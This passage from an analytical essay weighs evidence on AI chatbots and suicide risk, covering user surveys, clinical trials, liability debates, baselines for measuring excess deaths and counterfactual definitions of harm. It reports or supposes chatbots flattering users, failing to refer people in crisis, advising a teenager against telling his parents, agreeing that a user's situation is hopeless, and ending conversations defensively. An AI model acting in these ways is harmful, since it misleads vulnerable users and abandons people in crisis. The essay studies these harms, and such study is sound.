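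The 30 mentioned suicide unprompted, which counts in the survey's favour because others may have had the same experience without mentioning it. But people who quit Replika within a month could not take part, and neither could anyone who had died, so a survey of this kind misses people whom a chatbot failed, even if it finds those whom one saved. Maples and colleagues also had no comparison group of non-users, and they warn that selection bias limits the conclusions.

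The 3 per cent result is weak evidence, as scaling it up shows. Replika had almost 25 million users, and 3 per cent of them would be about 750,000 people, roughly as many as die by suicide worldwide in a year. That figure is not strictly impossible, because many people survive suicide attempts, but it is not credible.

The survey also dates from late 2021, when Replika combined a language model with scripts by clinical psychologists and referred users to a crisis line if they typed certain keywords. Its results are evidence about that version, not about today's Replika, and even less about ChatGPT.

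Surveys of young people are more recent and more representative. McBain, Bozick and colleagues surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 in early 2025 (*Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, 2025). About 13 per cent had sought advice from generative AI when they felt sad, angry or nervous, and almost 93 per cent of those had found it somewhat or very helpful. The team repeated the survey that November with slightly different wording (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, 2026). The share who had sought advice had risen to 19 per cent, or about 8 million people nationwide. Almost 92 per cent of them had found it helpful, but only 25 per cent chose "very helpful", and 63 per cent had told nobody about it.

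These figures show that many young people want this kind of help and that few regret asking, but not that anyone's health improved. The respondents had not necessarily been ill, and someone who felt nervous before an exam counts the same as someone with severe depression. McBain and colleagues also suggest that the ratings may partly reflect flattery. If so, the chatbot's flattery, which a court might call a defect, is inflating the evidence that the product is useful.

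### What the trials measured

The evidence is better for chatbots built to deliver therapy. The first clinical trial of a generative therapy chatbot tested Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College had been developing since 2019. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to Therabot or a waiting list. After four and eight weeks, the Therabot users' symptoms had improved more than those of the people on the waiting list. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), symptoms fell by an average of 51 per cent in users with depression and 31 per cent in those with anxiety, while concerns about weight and body image fell by 19 per cent in those at risk of an eating disorder.

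The 51 per cent is a before-and-after figure, so it includes any improvement that would have happened without Therabot. A waiting list is also a weak comparison, because people on it know they are getting nothing, and the trial can't separate the effect of the chatbot's words from the effect of having something to turn to every day.

Staff supervising the Therabot trial had to step in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user mentioning suicidal thoughts, and corrected inappropriate responses 13 times. With 106 users, that is about one safety intervention for every seven people. At that rate, a million similar patients would need about 140,000 over the same period. Heinz himself said that no generative AI was ready to work in mental health without supervision, so the trial supports using a chatbot with a clinical team behind it but provides little evidence for using one unsupervised.

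The 2026 trials had mixed results. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared a therapy chatbot called Kai with group therapy and a waiting list among 977 distressed Israeli students. After 12 weeks, Kai's users scored about two points better on a 21-point anxiety scale than either of the other groups. More than half of that gap arose because the other groups got worse. The waiting list's average score rose by 1.2 points, while that of Kai's users fell by 0.9. Lonely students used Kai about twice as much as others and benefited more, partly for that reason. That is encouraging over three months, but dependence would also begin with heavy use by lonely people. Clinicians reviewed the conversations that the software flagged, and the trial excluded students with severe psychiatric disorders.

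Other purpose-built chatbots did less well. A trial across several institutions, *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), found no effect of its app on depression, anxiety or stress, perhaps because the participants were mostly well to begin with. In *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention*, patients waiting for therapy in London's health service improved by almost the same amount whether or not they had the chatbot Wysa, but 30 of the 76 dropped out. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that access to a generative chatbot did not reduce new and expectant mothers' anxiety or depression over a year.

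A pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials found that generative chatbots had a small average effect on depression, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Yesil (2026) explains in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* that 14 of the trials had a high risk of bias, and that under a stricter statistical method the result was compatible with no effect. The analysis found no significant effect on anxiety.

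The products discussed so far were built for therapy or wellbeing, but most people who confide in a chatbot use a general-purpose one. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) notes that little research compares people who use chatbots with people who abstain. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) report a small trial that did so for ChatGPT. They assigned 147 adults to use a therapy app, ChatGPT or neither for three weeks. The ChatGPT group had to talk to it three times a week about whatever was bothering them. On one of two depression scales, the therapy app and ChatGPT groups both did better than the group that used neither, by a little under half a standard deviation, and neither chatbot outperformed the other. The trial found no significant change in anxiety, wellbeing or scores on the second depression scale.

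This is the most direct evidence that ChatGPT can help people who feel low, and it weakly suggests that specialised therapy design adds less than its makers hope. The evidence is tentative because the comparison between ChatGPT and nothing was exploratory, only 60 people used ChatGPT, and everybody knew which group they were in. The trial also excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment. Participants followed a schedule, with reminders twice a week, so their use was not much like that of someone who opens the app alone in the middle of the night.

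Trials of this size can detect a benefit but not a rare catastrophe. Kuta and colleagues recorded no safety incidents. If none of *n* people suffers a harm, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its rate is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. For the 60 ChatGPT users, that is 5 per cent. To show that the risk of death was below HSE's public limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, researchers would have to follow 30,000 users for a year without a death caused by the chatbot. The absence of deaths in these trials therefore cannot be fairly weighed against their measured benefits.

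### Many small benefits and one death

Even perfect data would leave a moral problem, because the people who benefit from a chatbot are mostly not the people who die. HSE remarked that electricity kills some people and saves more. This is a strong defence when a product both causes and prevents deaths. If the hypothetical chatbot causes 1,200 deaths a year and prevents 3,000, withdrawing it would lead to 1,800 more deaths a year, which hardly seems compassionate. But nobody knows how many deaths any real chatbot prevents. If the number is close to zero, the benefits are mostly saved time, better spreadsheets and some comfort.

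If benefits and harms are added up across people, enough saved time could outweigh a death. The philosopher John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that adding them up this way ignores the distinction between persons. Someone who endures a painful operation to walk again gets the benefit herself, but when a society lets one person suffer so that others gain, no one experiences both the suffering and all the gains and finds the whole worthwhile.

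T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) gives the best-known example of the problem of weighing small benefits to many people against a serious harm to one. A man is trapped by equipment in a television station and is receiving painful electric shocks. The station can free him only by interrupting its broadcast of a football match that millions are watching. Scanlon thinks the station must free him, however large the audience. If he is right, small benefits from a chatbot, such as tidier spreadsheets, could not justify a death, no matter how many users received them.

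Taken strictly, this would also forbid most of modern life. Alastair Norcross, who defends adding up benefits, observed in the 1990s that people think it fine to drive to a shop for headache pills, although driving carries a small risk of death. If enough people do it, somebody will die so that others can relieve their headaches. Scanlon's supporters often reply that each driver accepts a small risk for his own benefit, so the policy can be justified to every driver before anyone knows who will die.

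If the average user's annual risk of one in a million is valued at £2, the chatbot is worth the risk to anyone at that level who gets more than £2 of benefit a year, as nearly everybody does. For a user whose crisis lasts all year, with a risk of 1 in 1,500, the benefit would have to exceed about £1,300 a year, and probably more, since people usually demand extra for running a high risk. A chatbot that helps him get through the night may well be worth that much to him, but one that only helps with his tax return is not, and he gains nothing from the benefits to a billion other users.

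So the benefits have to reach the same people who bear the risk, and help with spreadsheets mostly doesn't. The defence is also weaker when the person at risk has been identified. The driver on the way to the shop is one of millions who might have an accident, while Jones is a particular man whom the station's staff can see. A user in crisis is at first like the driver, one of many who might be harmed. Once the company's classifier flags his conversation, he is more like Jones, an identified person whom the company could help at a modest cost. The convenience of a billion others may justify releasing a chatbot that will sometimes do harm, but it doesn't justify ignoring him after he has been flagged.

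### Whether liability makes chatbots safer

Courts and legislators disagree about who should do this weighing, and whether a company should be liable for getting it wrong. In April 2026, the law professor Jess Miers and the law student Ray Yeh argued in Transformer that liability would make chatbots worse at helping people. Because a company can't tell in advance which conversation a lawyer will later connect with a death, it will protect itself in all of them by pushing a crisis line at the first sign of sadness or by ending the conversation. Some users already know about the crisis line and came to the chatbot for something else. Miers and Yeh think these responses can deepen shame and stop people from confiding. They also expect companies to invest less in detecting distress if detection exposes them to lawsuits.

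Liability can lead a company to choose a chatbot design that saves fewer lives. Suppose one design keeps talking to people in despair, and each year prevents 50 suicides and contributes to 10. Another ends the conversation, and each year prevents 5 and contributes to 2. The first saves 40 lives on balance and the second saves 3. But the company pays damages for 10 deaths under the first design and 2 under the second, and nobody rewards it for the lives it saves. If it follows its lawyers' advice, it will choose the second design, even though that design saves 37 fewer lives a year.

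Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* supports its claim with a precedent. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, an American court left online services that moderated their users' posts more exposed to lawsuits than services that did nothing. Congress responded with Section 230, which shields online services from most liability for users' posts and for moderating them. Miers and Yeh suggest that legislators consider a similar shield for chatbots. Techdirt adds that in about half of suicides, the person had told a doctor within the previous month or so that they had no such intention, so it is unreasonable to expect a chatbot company to predict suicides that clinicians can't.

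This describes a harsher law than most courts apply. To win under the risk-utility test, a family has to show a defect and a better design, not merely a connection between a conversation and a death. The company can argue that its own design saves lives. If ending conversations abruptly is as dangerous as Miers and Yeh believe, a chatbot designed to do so would itself be defective. But defending a lawsuit is expensive even if the company wins, and a jury will find it easier to picture one dead teenager than 50 people who are still alive. The incentive Miers and Yeh describe is probably real, though weaker than they suggest.

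Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (November 2026) makes the opposite case for children. The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, wants Congress to impose a duty of care on companies to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harms to minors. Companies would have to test their chatbots for these harms and publish the results. No federal law specifically requires this now, and the group says companies have kept only half of the general safety promises they made to the White House in 2023. Parents cannot rely on the market either, because teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards, which is a reason for the rules to cover every company at once.

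The group's best argument is also about incentives. A chatbot company earns money from attention, and leaked documents showed Meta training chatbots to message users first to bring them back. Without liability, a company that makes its chatbot less engaging to protect lonely teenagers bears the whole cost, while the benefit goes to families who pay it nothing. A liability shield would leave that incentive in place. *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* (Nonnecke, 2026), written on behalf of the same group, argues that lawsuits alone also come too late. Congress did not wait for courts to make cars and toys safe, and both industries survived. Nonnecke expects the duty to be lighter for start-ups, because what is reasonable depends on a company's resources.

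Whether a duty of care answers Miers and Yeh depends on how officials and courts measure reasonable care. It would seem to, since a reasonable company would not use a response that it knew to be harmful. Americans for Responsible Innovation cite an October test in which Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy organisation, rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk", partly because it did not reliably refer teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. That failing is serious, but a test that counts referrals, as SB 243's annual reports do, rewards a company for answering every sad message with a phone number, which is the behaviour that Miers and Yeh predict.

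The duty would work better if companies had to show what happens to users after the chatbot responds. A legislature could offer partial protection from liability to a company that compared how users fared after its crisis response and after an alternative, published the results, and adopted whichever response did better. Such a company would no longer benefit from ending conversations with people in crisis. However, if a well-tested chatbot contributed to a death, the family might get nothing unless the state or the industry paid into a compensation fund, as American vaccine manufacturers do for the few people whom vaccines injure.

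## Choosing the baseline

A company that tests its crisis response against an alternative must first choose the alternative, and that choice can determine the result. A *baseline* is the rate of harm used for comparison, and the *excess risk* is the amount by which the observed rate exceeds it. The hypothetical chatbot's 1,200 additional deaths a year are additional only relative to some baseline, and for a real chatbot someone has to choose that baseline.

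### Five baselines and five verdicts

People who argue about chatbots use at least five baselines, often without naming them:

- *No harm at all*, so that any death counts against the chatbot.
- *The background rate*, meaning how often the harm happens in the general population.
- *The help a person would otherwise have had*, which might be a therapist, a crisis line, a friend, a search engine or nothing.
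- *The previous version* of the same chatbot.
- *A competing model* from another company.

Suppose a million people with suicidal thoughts confide in the new version of a companion chatbot for a year, and 300 of them die by suicide. In the table, the background rate is the real global rate, and the other expected figures are invented.

| Baseline | Deaths expected among the million | The new version's 300 deaths |
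|---|---|---|
| No harm at all | 0 | 300 more |
| Background rate | 90 | 210 more |
| Help they would otherwise have had | 350 | 50 fewer |
| Previous version | 400 | 100 fewer |
| Competing model | 250 | 50 more |

The company can truthfully announce that its new version saves 100 lives a year even if a bereaved family's lawyer is right that a competitor's chatbot would have saved 50 more.

The background rate is a poor choice here, because most people in the general population aren't suicidal. The no-harm baseline is not much better, because some people in a group this ill will die whatever they use, so no chatbot that talked to them could pass. A no-harm baseline suits failures that a company can rule out completely, such as giving people the wrong number for a crisis line.

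Each of the other baselines suits a particular decision. A company deciding whether to release an update should compare it with the previous version. A court deciding whether a safer design was available should look at competing models. A regulator deciding whether people are better off with the chatbot at all needs to know what help they would have without it.

The help users would have found without the chatbot is the hardest baseline to estimate because it differs from person to person. Suppose a million users are all equally ill. Without the chatbot, 100,000 of them would have seen a therapist or called a crisis line, and 20 of those would have died. Another 300,000 would have confided in a friend, and 90 would have died. The remaining 600,000 would have searched the web or told nobody, and 240 would have died. If chatbot users die at the same rate whatever help they would otherwise have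 had, the deaths in these groups are 30, 90 and 180. The chatbot then prevents 60 deaths among people who would have had almost no help and causes 10 among people who would have had better help. The net figure of 50 lives saved doesn't show those 10 deaths, some of which the company might prevent by sending people who have a therapist back to the therapist.

### The background calculation

Weaver, Bertolacci and colleagues (2025), in *Global, regional, and national burden of suicide, 1990–2021*, estimated that 746,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or about 9 per 100,000 after adjustment for age. If a chatbot's 1.2 billion users died at that rate:

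1.2 billion × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 108,000 deaths a year

Without the age adjustment the total is about 113,000, so 110,000 is a fair round figure. That is about 300 users a day who would die even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. A newspaper could therefore report a different user's death every morning for years without the chatbot having caused any of them.

If the chatbot raised the rate by 1 per cent, it would cause about 1,100 additional deaths a year, nearly as many as the hypothetical chatbot does. The total would vary by chance by only about 330 (the square root of 110,000), so researchers could detect 1,100 more deaths if they knew exactly how many to expect.

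Researchers don't know the worldwide number of suicides to within 1 per cent. Weaver and colleagues give a range of 692,000 to 800,000, about 7 per cent either side of their estimate. The World Health Organization's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* gives 727,000 for the same year, which differs from their estimate by far more than 1,100. Death certificates also miss many suicides. For 2015, Weaver and colleagues added 75,149 deaths to the 303,541 recorded as suicides, most of them deaths of undetermined intent.

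The background suicide rate also changes over time. It fell from 14.9 per 100,000 in 1990 to 9.0 in 2021, an average of about 1.6 per cent a year. If a chatbot raised the rate by 1 per cent over a typical year, the overall rate would still fall, but more slowly.

### Who the users are

The expected number of suicides among ChatGPT's users depends heavily on where they live, and they are not a random sample of humanity. *Prevalence, incidence, and Disability-Adjusted Life Years of self-harm and suicide mortality* reports a 2021 suicide rate of 19.2 per 100,000 in eastern Europe and 3.4 in the Middle East and North Africa. If all 1.2 billion users had the eastern European rate, about 230,000 would die by suicide each year, compared with about 41,000 at the Middle East and North Africa rate.

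Age matters almost as much. *Public Awareness and Perceptions of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* (Aubel, Lund and colleagues, 2026) reports a US suicide rate of 11.0 per 100,000 among people aged 10 to 24 in 2021, and 40.7 among men aged 75 and over in 2023. A chatbot used mostly by American teenagers should therefore have a lower suicide rate among its users than one used mostly by older American men, even if its responses are worse. The gap between young people in different countries is smaller. *Global patterns and trends of suicide mortality and years of life lost* reports rates of 4.4 to 7.8 per 100,000 among adolescents and young adults, depending on how developed their countries are. Sex matters too, since more than twice as many men as women die by suicide.

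Researchers can correct for age, sex and country if the company tells them who its users are. Self-selection is harder to correct for. Some people start using a chatbot because they are already in despair. Suppose that 1 per cent of the 1.2 billion users did so, and that their risk was already 20 times the average. Those 12 million people would have about 21,600 deaths a year instead of 1,080. A researcher who applied the world's rate to all users would wrongly attribute roughly 20,000 deaths to the chatbot, almost 20 times the 1 per cent effect. The error could also go the other way if people with jobs and good health are more likely to use a chatbot for work, because their low death rate could hide real harm to others.

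### Altman's 1,500 deaths a week

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did a background calculation of this kind in an interview with Tucker Carlson on 10 September 2025 (transcribed in The Singju Post, 2025). He said that 15,000 people a week die by suicide and that about 10 per cent of the world talks to ChatGPT. He concluded that about 1,500 people a week talk to ChatGPT and still die by suicide. He said that they "probably talked about it" and that "we probably didn't save their lives".

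Altman's weekly total of suicides is slightly high. Fortune (2025) compared it with the World Health Organization's figure of about 720,000 a year, or just under 14,000 a week. A bigger assumption is that ChatGPT's users die by suicide at the same rate as everybody else. Altman did not say that OpenAI had counted any deaths, and he added the caveat "assuming this is right". His arithmetic also doesn't show that these people had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, because the 1,500 includes users who only asked it for unrelated help, such as translating menus.

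If a tenth of the world eats rice for breakfast, the same calculation gives about 1,500 suicides a week among rice-eaters, and it would give the same result for any other activity that common. Altman assumed the users' suicide rate instead of measuring it, so his estimate is not evidence for or against ChatGPT harming people. He would have arrived at much the same number if ChatGPT had doubled its users' risk or halved it.

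With 1.2 billion weekly users, the calculation now gives about 2,100 deaths a week. The increase comes from ChatGPT's growth, not from how it responds to people in despair.

Altman then wondered whether ChatGPT could have "said something better" to those who died. The baseline here is a better chatbot, which is much more demanding than the background rate. It is also more useful to OpenAI, which can change what ChatGPT writes but not how many people are suicidal.

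### A crisis line as the alternative

For some users, the alternative to a chatbot is a crisis line, and there is recent evidence of what one can achieve. In July 2022 the United States replaced its national line's ten-digit number with 988 and expanded the service, at a cost of more than $1.5 billion. A study by Patel, Liu and Jena, published in *JAMA* in April 2026, used death records going back to 1999 to project how many people aged 15 to 34 would have died by suicide without the change.

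AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) reports 35,529 youth suicide deaths between July 2022 and December 2024, which is 4,372 (11 per cent) fewer than the 39,901 expected. Deaths were 18.2 per cent below expectation in the ten states where answered calls rose most (by 146 per cent), and 10.6 per cent below in the ten where they rose least (by 24 per cent).

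The researchers also looked for changes where 988 should have made little or no difference. Suicides among people aged 65 and over, who use the line less, were only 4.5 per cent below the expected number. Deaths from cancer did not change significantly, and suicides among young people in England, which had no comparable new line, did not fall similarly.

The study still can't establish how many of the 4,372 people the 988 hotline saved. Shastri (2026) reports in *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch* that the researchers could not say the hotline was the sole cause, and that suicide was falling in the country as a whole. Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, a mental health policy researcher, pointed out in Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline* that states with more calls may also have spent more on other kinds of prevention.

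The states where calls hardly rose are the strongest reason to doubt that extra calls caused the whole fall in deaths. A straight line fitted to the two groups of states implies that a state with no increase in calls would still have had about 9 per cent fewer deaths than expected. Two points are weak evidence for a linear trend, but they suggest that much of the fall had another cause, or that the projection was too high. The study also measured the effect of expanding an existing phone line and making it easier to reach, not the effect of having a phone line instead of none.

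The English figures are evidence against any claim by a chatbot company to have caused the same fall in deaths. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, four months after 988, but English teenagers had it too. This method also could not detect a small harm from chatbots. The range around the expected number of deaths was about 2.4 per cent either way, so a 1 per cent effect would fall within it.

If 988 saved even a quarter of the 4,372, it is a demanding baseline for anyone who would have called it. A chatbot could harm such a person by keeping them talking all night without mentioning the line, even if nothing it wrote was harmful. But many users would probably not have called. In Ueda-Ballmer's survey of adults under 50, far more said they might seek support from generative AI than from 988. For people who would not have called, the fair comparison is with a friend, a search engine or no help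 at all.

### At least as good as before

Transport regulators often avoid deciding how safe is safe enough by requiring a new system to be at least as safe as what it replaces. In France this rule is called *globalement au moins équivalent* (GAME), or "overall at least equivalent". It applies to new guided public transport, such as trams and metros, according to STRMTG, the state body that oversees their safety. *Décret 2022-664 du 25 avril 2022* (2022), published by the French rail safety authority, EPSF, contains a similar rule for railway lines. A new vehicle or installation must leave the line's overall safety at least equal to its existing level, or to that of lines with comparable services. The comparison includes staff and third parties as well as passengers. France now applies the principle to automated road transport too, and STRMTG's 122-page *Guide technique relatif à la démonstration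 « GAME » pour les STRA* (2025) explains how to demonstrate equivalence.

In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving held that authorities should license automated vehicles only if the vehicles can be expected to do less harm than human drivers, which it called a positive balance of risks. It accepted that some unavoidable risk would remain.

A chatbot company could apply the French rule to its own updates fairly easily, since the previous version is an obvious baseline, but it would need a test it could run on both versions. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes one for conversations about suicide. A language model plays 100 fictional users, 90 at some risk of suicide and 10 at none, and talks to the chatbot for up to 30 turns. Another model judges whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, was supportive and stayed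 within the limits of what an AI should do. Its judgments agreed with clinicians' judgments about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another.

Belli and colleagues ran the test on chatbots from four leading companies, so it can also supply the competing-model baseline. But it measures behaviour, not deaths. Each conversation starts afresh, so the test would miss a harm that builds up over months. It also covers only the chatbot's words, so a company that relies on a crisis banner or human reviewers gets no credit for them.

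Under an "at least as good" rule, harm can build up over successive versions, because no test is perfectly precise and a slightly worse version can pass as equivalent. Suppose a company releases ten versions, each causing 4 per cent more harm than the last, and its test cannot detect differences smaller than 5 per cent. Every release passes, but the tenth causes almost 50 per cent more harm than the original. This matters more for chatbots than for trains, because a train lasts for decades and a chatbot company can release ten versions in two or three years. The company should therefore compare each release with a fixed earlier version as well as with the one just before it.

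"Overall" also allows trade-offs. A new tram may be worse in one respect if it is better in others. A new model might deepen more delusions but prevent more suicides. To judge whether it was equivalent overall, the company would have to decide how many deepened delusions one prevented suicide offsets.

### What robotaxis have and chatbots lack

Driverless taxis show how informative a good baseline can be. Waymo, which runs them in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its cars had 0.01 crashes involving serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the full distance, Waymo's cars had about 3 such crashes, and human drivers would have had about 58.

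These are the company's own figures, but an independent study supports the same conclusion. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, compared about 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion human ones. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68 per cent lower. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix but 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, which Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests may reflect inconsistent reporting. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers.

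Waymo has to report even a scratch, while human drivers often don't report one, so *Rise of the machines*, the IIHS study, uses the description of each Waymo crash to decide whether a reasonable person would have told the police. For its own comparison, Waymo uses human crashes from the same counties and kinds of road, gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and adjusts for the third of injury crashes that nobody reports. Location matters because human drivers have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile in Waymo's part of San Francisco as in its part of Phoenix.

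People disagree about which human driver should be the baseline. Streetsblog USA argues that the average driver sets far too low a bar. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of state road-safety offices, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be "flawless" while accepting the human record. This amounts to using the no-harm baseline for machines and the status quo for people. Waymo would like to compare its crash rates with those of sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. It also says that beating the average driver does not prove its cars are safe enough, and that it decides this through a separate safety case before release. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) says that patchy reporting across the United States makes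 wider comparisons difficult.

All of these comparisons measure exposure in miles, which works for both human drivers and robotaxis. Someone who doesn't take a robotaxi usually makes the same trip in another car, and the authorities already estimate how many miles people drive and how many crashes they have. Chatbots have no comparable unit. OpenAI can count conversations, but nobody counts how often people confide in a friend, or how many of them die afterwards. A crash also happens during a particular mile, while a suicide may come weeks after a conversation with a chatbot, and the person may have talked to other chatbots and family members in the meantime.

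A rate per conversation can fall while deaths rise, so the nearest equivalent to a mile may be a week in crisis. OpenAI's estimate of suicidal planning implies about 93.6 million such weeks a year among ChatGPT's users. The hypothetical chatbot's 1,200 additional deaths would be about 1.3 per 100,000 of those weeks. The same figure is missing for people who spend a week in crisis without a chatbot.

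Researchers could estimate it by recruiting people in crisis, some who use a chatbot and others who use a crisis line or nothing, and following them for several months. Deaths would be too rare to compare in a study of ordinary size, but WHO estimates that more than 20 people may attempt suicide for every adult who dies by it, so a study that counted attempts would need far fewer participants. Researchers would have to ask participants about attempts, though, and those who stopped answering might be the ones who had come to most harm.

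## When a chatbot leaves someone worse off

A regulator can compare users with a baseline to find out whether they die more or less often than expected, but cannot tell from this whether the chatbot harmed any one of them. A bereaved family and a court need to know whether it harmed a particular person, and answering that requires a definition of harm.

### The counterfactual account

*Counterfactual harm* is harm measured by how much worse off a person is than they would have been without the product. The idea comes from the counterfactual comparative account, which Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, call the most widely accepted definition of harm. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states it formally: an event harms someone overall if and only if that person is better off in the closest possible world where the event does not occur. The closest possible world is the one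 that differs from ours only as much as it must for the event not to happen. For a chatbot's reply, the argument goes:

1. The chatbot gave the reply.
2. If it had not, the user's life would have gone in some particular way.
3. That life would have been better, on the whole, than the one the user actually had.
4. Therefore the reply harmed the user overall.

The account's "if and only if" also means that a reply did no harm if the user would have been no better off otherwise.

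Step 2 is the hardest to prove because nobody can observe how the person's life would otherwise have gone. Even if someone could, the definition would still be a problem, because it seems to count some things as harms that aren't and miss some that are.

### Four users in crisis

A woman tells a chatbot that she cannot go on. It replies kindly but doesn't mention a crisis line, and she dies by suicide that week. Suppose that without the chatbot she would have told nobody and would still have died. Then having the chatbot did not harm her. Suppose also that she would have called a crisis line if the chatbot had named one, and would have survived. Then its failure to name one did harm her. Both conclusions can be true because the first is about the whole conversation and the second is about one omission.

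If omissions can be harms, however, almost any failure to benefit someone can be a harm. In the standard example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the counterfactual comparative account implies that Batman harmed him. *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022) describes cases like this as one of the most serious challenges to the account.

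Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, deal with this problem by adding a default, a level of well-being below which an outcome can count as a harm. They leave the choice of default open, but it often depends on what the person could reasonably expect. An American diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter, who depends on tips, while a diner in a country without tipping does not. For the woman in crisis, the default depends on what users are entitled to expect from a chatbot. California requires companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to a crisis line, so a user there can expect at least that, but not that the chatbot will keep her alive whatever happens. Courts may soon have to decide where the default lies between these two levels. Washenko (2026), in *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI*, reports on a parent who says that ChatGPT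 did not do enough to prevent their child's death.

A teenager tells a chatbot that he might talk to his parents about his suicidal thoughts, and it advises him not to. The account counts this advice as a harm if he would otherwise have told them and they would have got him help. Suppose that 40 per cent of teenagers in his position would have told a parent, and that telling a parent halves the risk of death over the next year from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. If the advice stops all of them from doing so, it causes 2 additional deaths per 1,000 teenagers who receive it. The other 60 per cent would have kept quiet anyway, so the advice does them no harm, although it is just as bad. A company shouldn't wait to find out which teenagers would have told a parent before it stops its chatbot from giving such advice.

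A man asks a chatbot for dangerous information, gets it, and dies by suicide. Without the chatbot, he would have found the same information on a website an hour later. According to the counterfactual account, the chatbot did not harm him. Neither did the website, since he never visited it. Philosophers call this *pre-emption*, and many of them think it refutes the account. In an example that Beckers and colleagues discuss, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits him. The heart attack surely harmed him, even though the cannonball would have killed him anyway.

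Beckers and colleagues respond by holding some of the actual facts fixed when they imagine the alternative. The cannonball did not in fact kill Batman. If that stays fixed and the heart attack is taken away, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death. Similarly, the man did not read the website. If that stays fixed, he would not have had the information without the chatbot, so the chatbot's answer was a cause of his death. Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, instead compares an act only with the alternatives that are relevant to the question someone is asking. Other philosophers argue that no repair has worked. Ben Bradley, whom Beckers and colleagues quote, would give up the notion of harm altogether as a "Frankensteinian jumble".

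A regulator still has to consider what would have happened without the chatbot. If every such user would have found the information elsewhere within the hour, a refusal would save none of them, but that is seldom certain. During that hour, a man might change his mind or a friend might call. If that happened to one in ten, refusing would save a tenth of them.

The last user is a widower who talks to a companion chatbot every night. Without it, he would have died in January. In June it agrees with him that his situation is hopeless, and he dies. The company will want to talk about the five more months that the chatbot as a whole gave him, which were a benefit if they were worth living. His children will want to talk about the June reply, which harmed him if a better one would have kept him alive.

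Beckers and colleagues give an example with the same structure. A self-driving car is about to hit a stationary car and swerves into a fence, which injures its driver, Bob. Hitting the stationary car would have injured him much more severely. In the manufacturer's view, these were the only two options, so the car harmed Bob but did not *strictly* harm him, because the alternative was worse. Bob claims that the car could also have alerted him, and that he would then have avoided both crashes. If he is right, the car strictly harmed him. Similarly, the chatbot company compares its product with no chatbot, and the family compares it with a better chatbot. Evidence that the company's previous version would have answered the widower well would show that a better chatbot was an option.

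### Equal averages, different harm

Richens and colleagues turned the counterfactual account into a formula. Let U₁ be how well off a person is, and U₀ how well off they would have been under some default action, such as no treatment. Then:

harm = average of max(0, U₀ − U₁)

benefit = average of max(0, U₁ − U₀)

Each person counts towards either benefit or harm, and benefit minus harm equals the average change in well-being. Two policies can therefore have the same average effect but do different amounts of harm.

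Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. For every 100 patients, the results are:

| | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who die | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Patients who live but would have died untreated | 0 | 30 | 40 |
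| Patients who die but would have lived untreated | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Net lives saved | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Richens and colleagues say that doctors consistently prefer Treatment 1. To represent this preference, they subtract λ × harm from the average outcome, where λ measures how averse the decision-maker is to causing harm. They tested this on a statistical model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. A dose somewhat below the one with the best average effect kept 98 per cent of the improvement and did a tenth of the harm. A company that tuned its chatbot only for the best average outcome might similarly miss a version that does much less harm and is almost as helpful on average.

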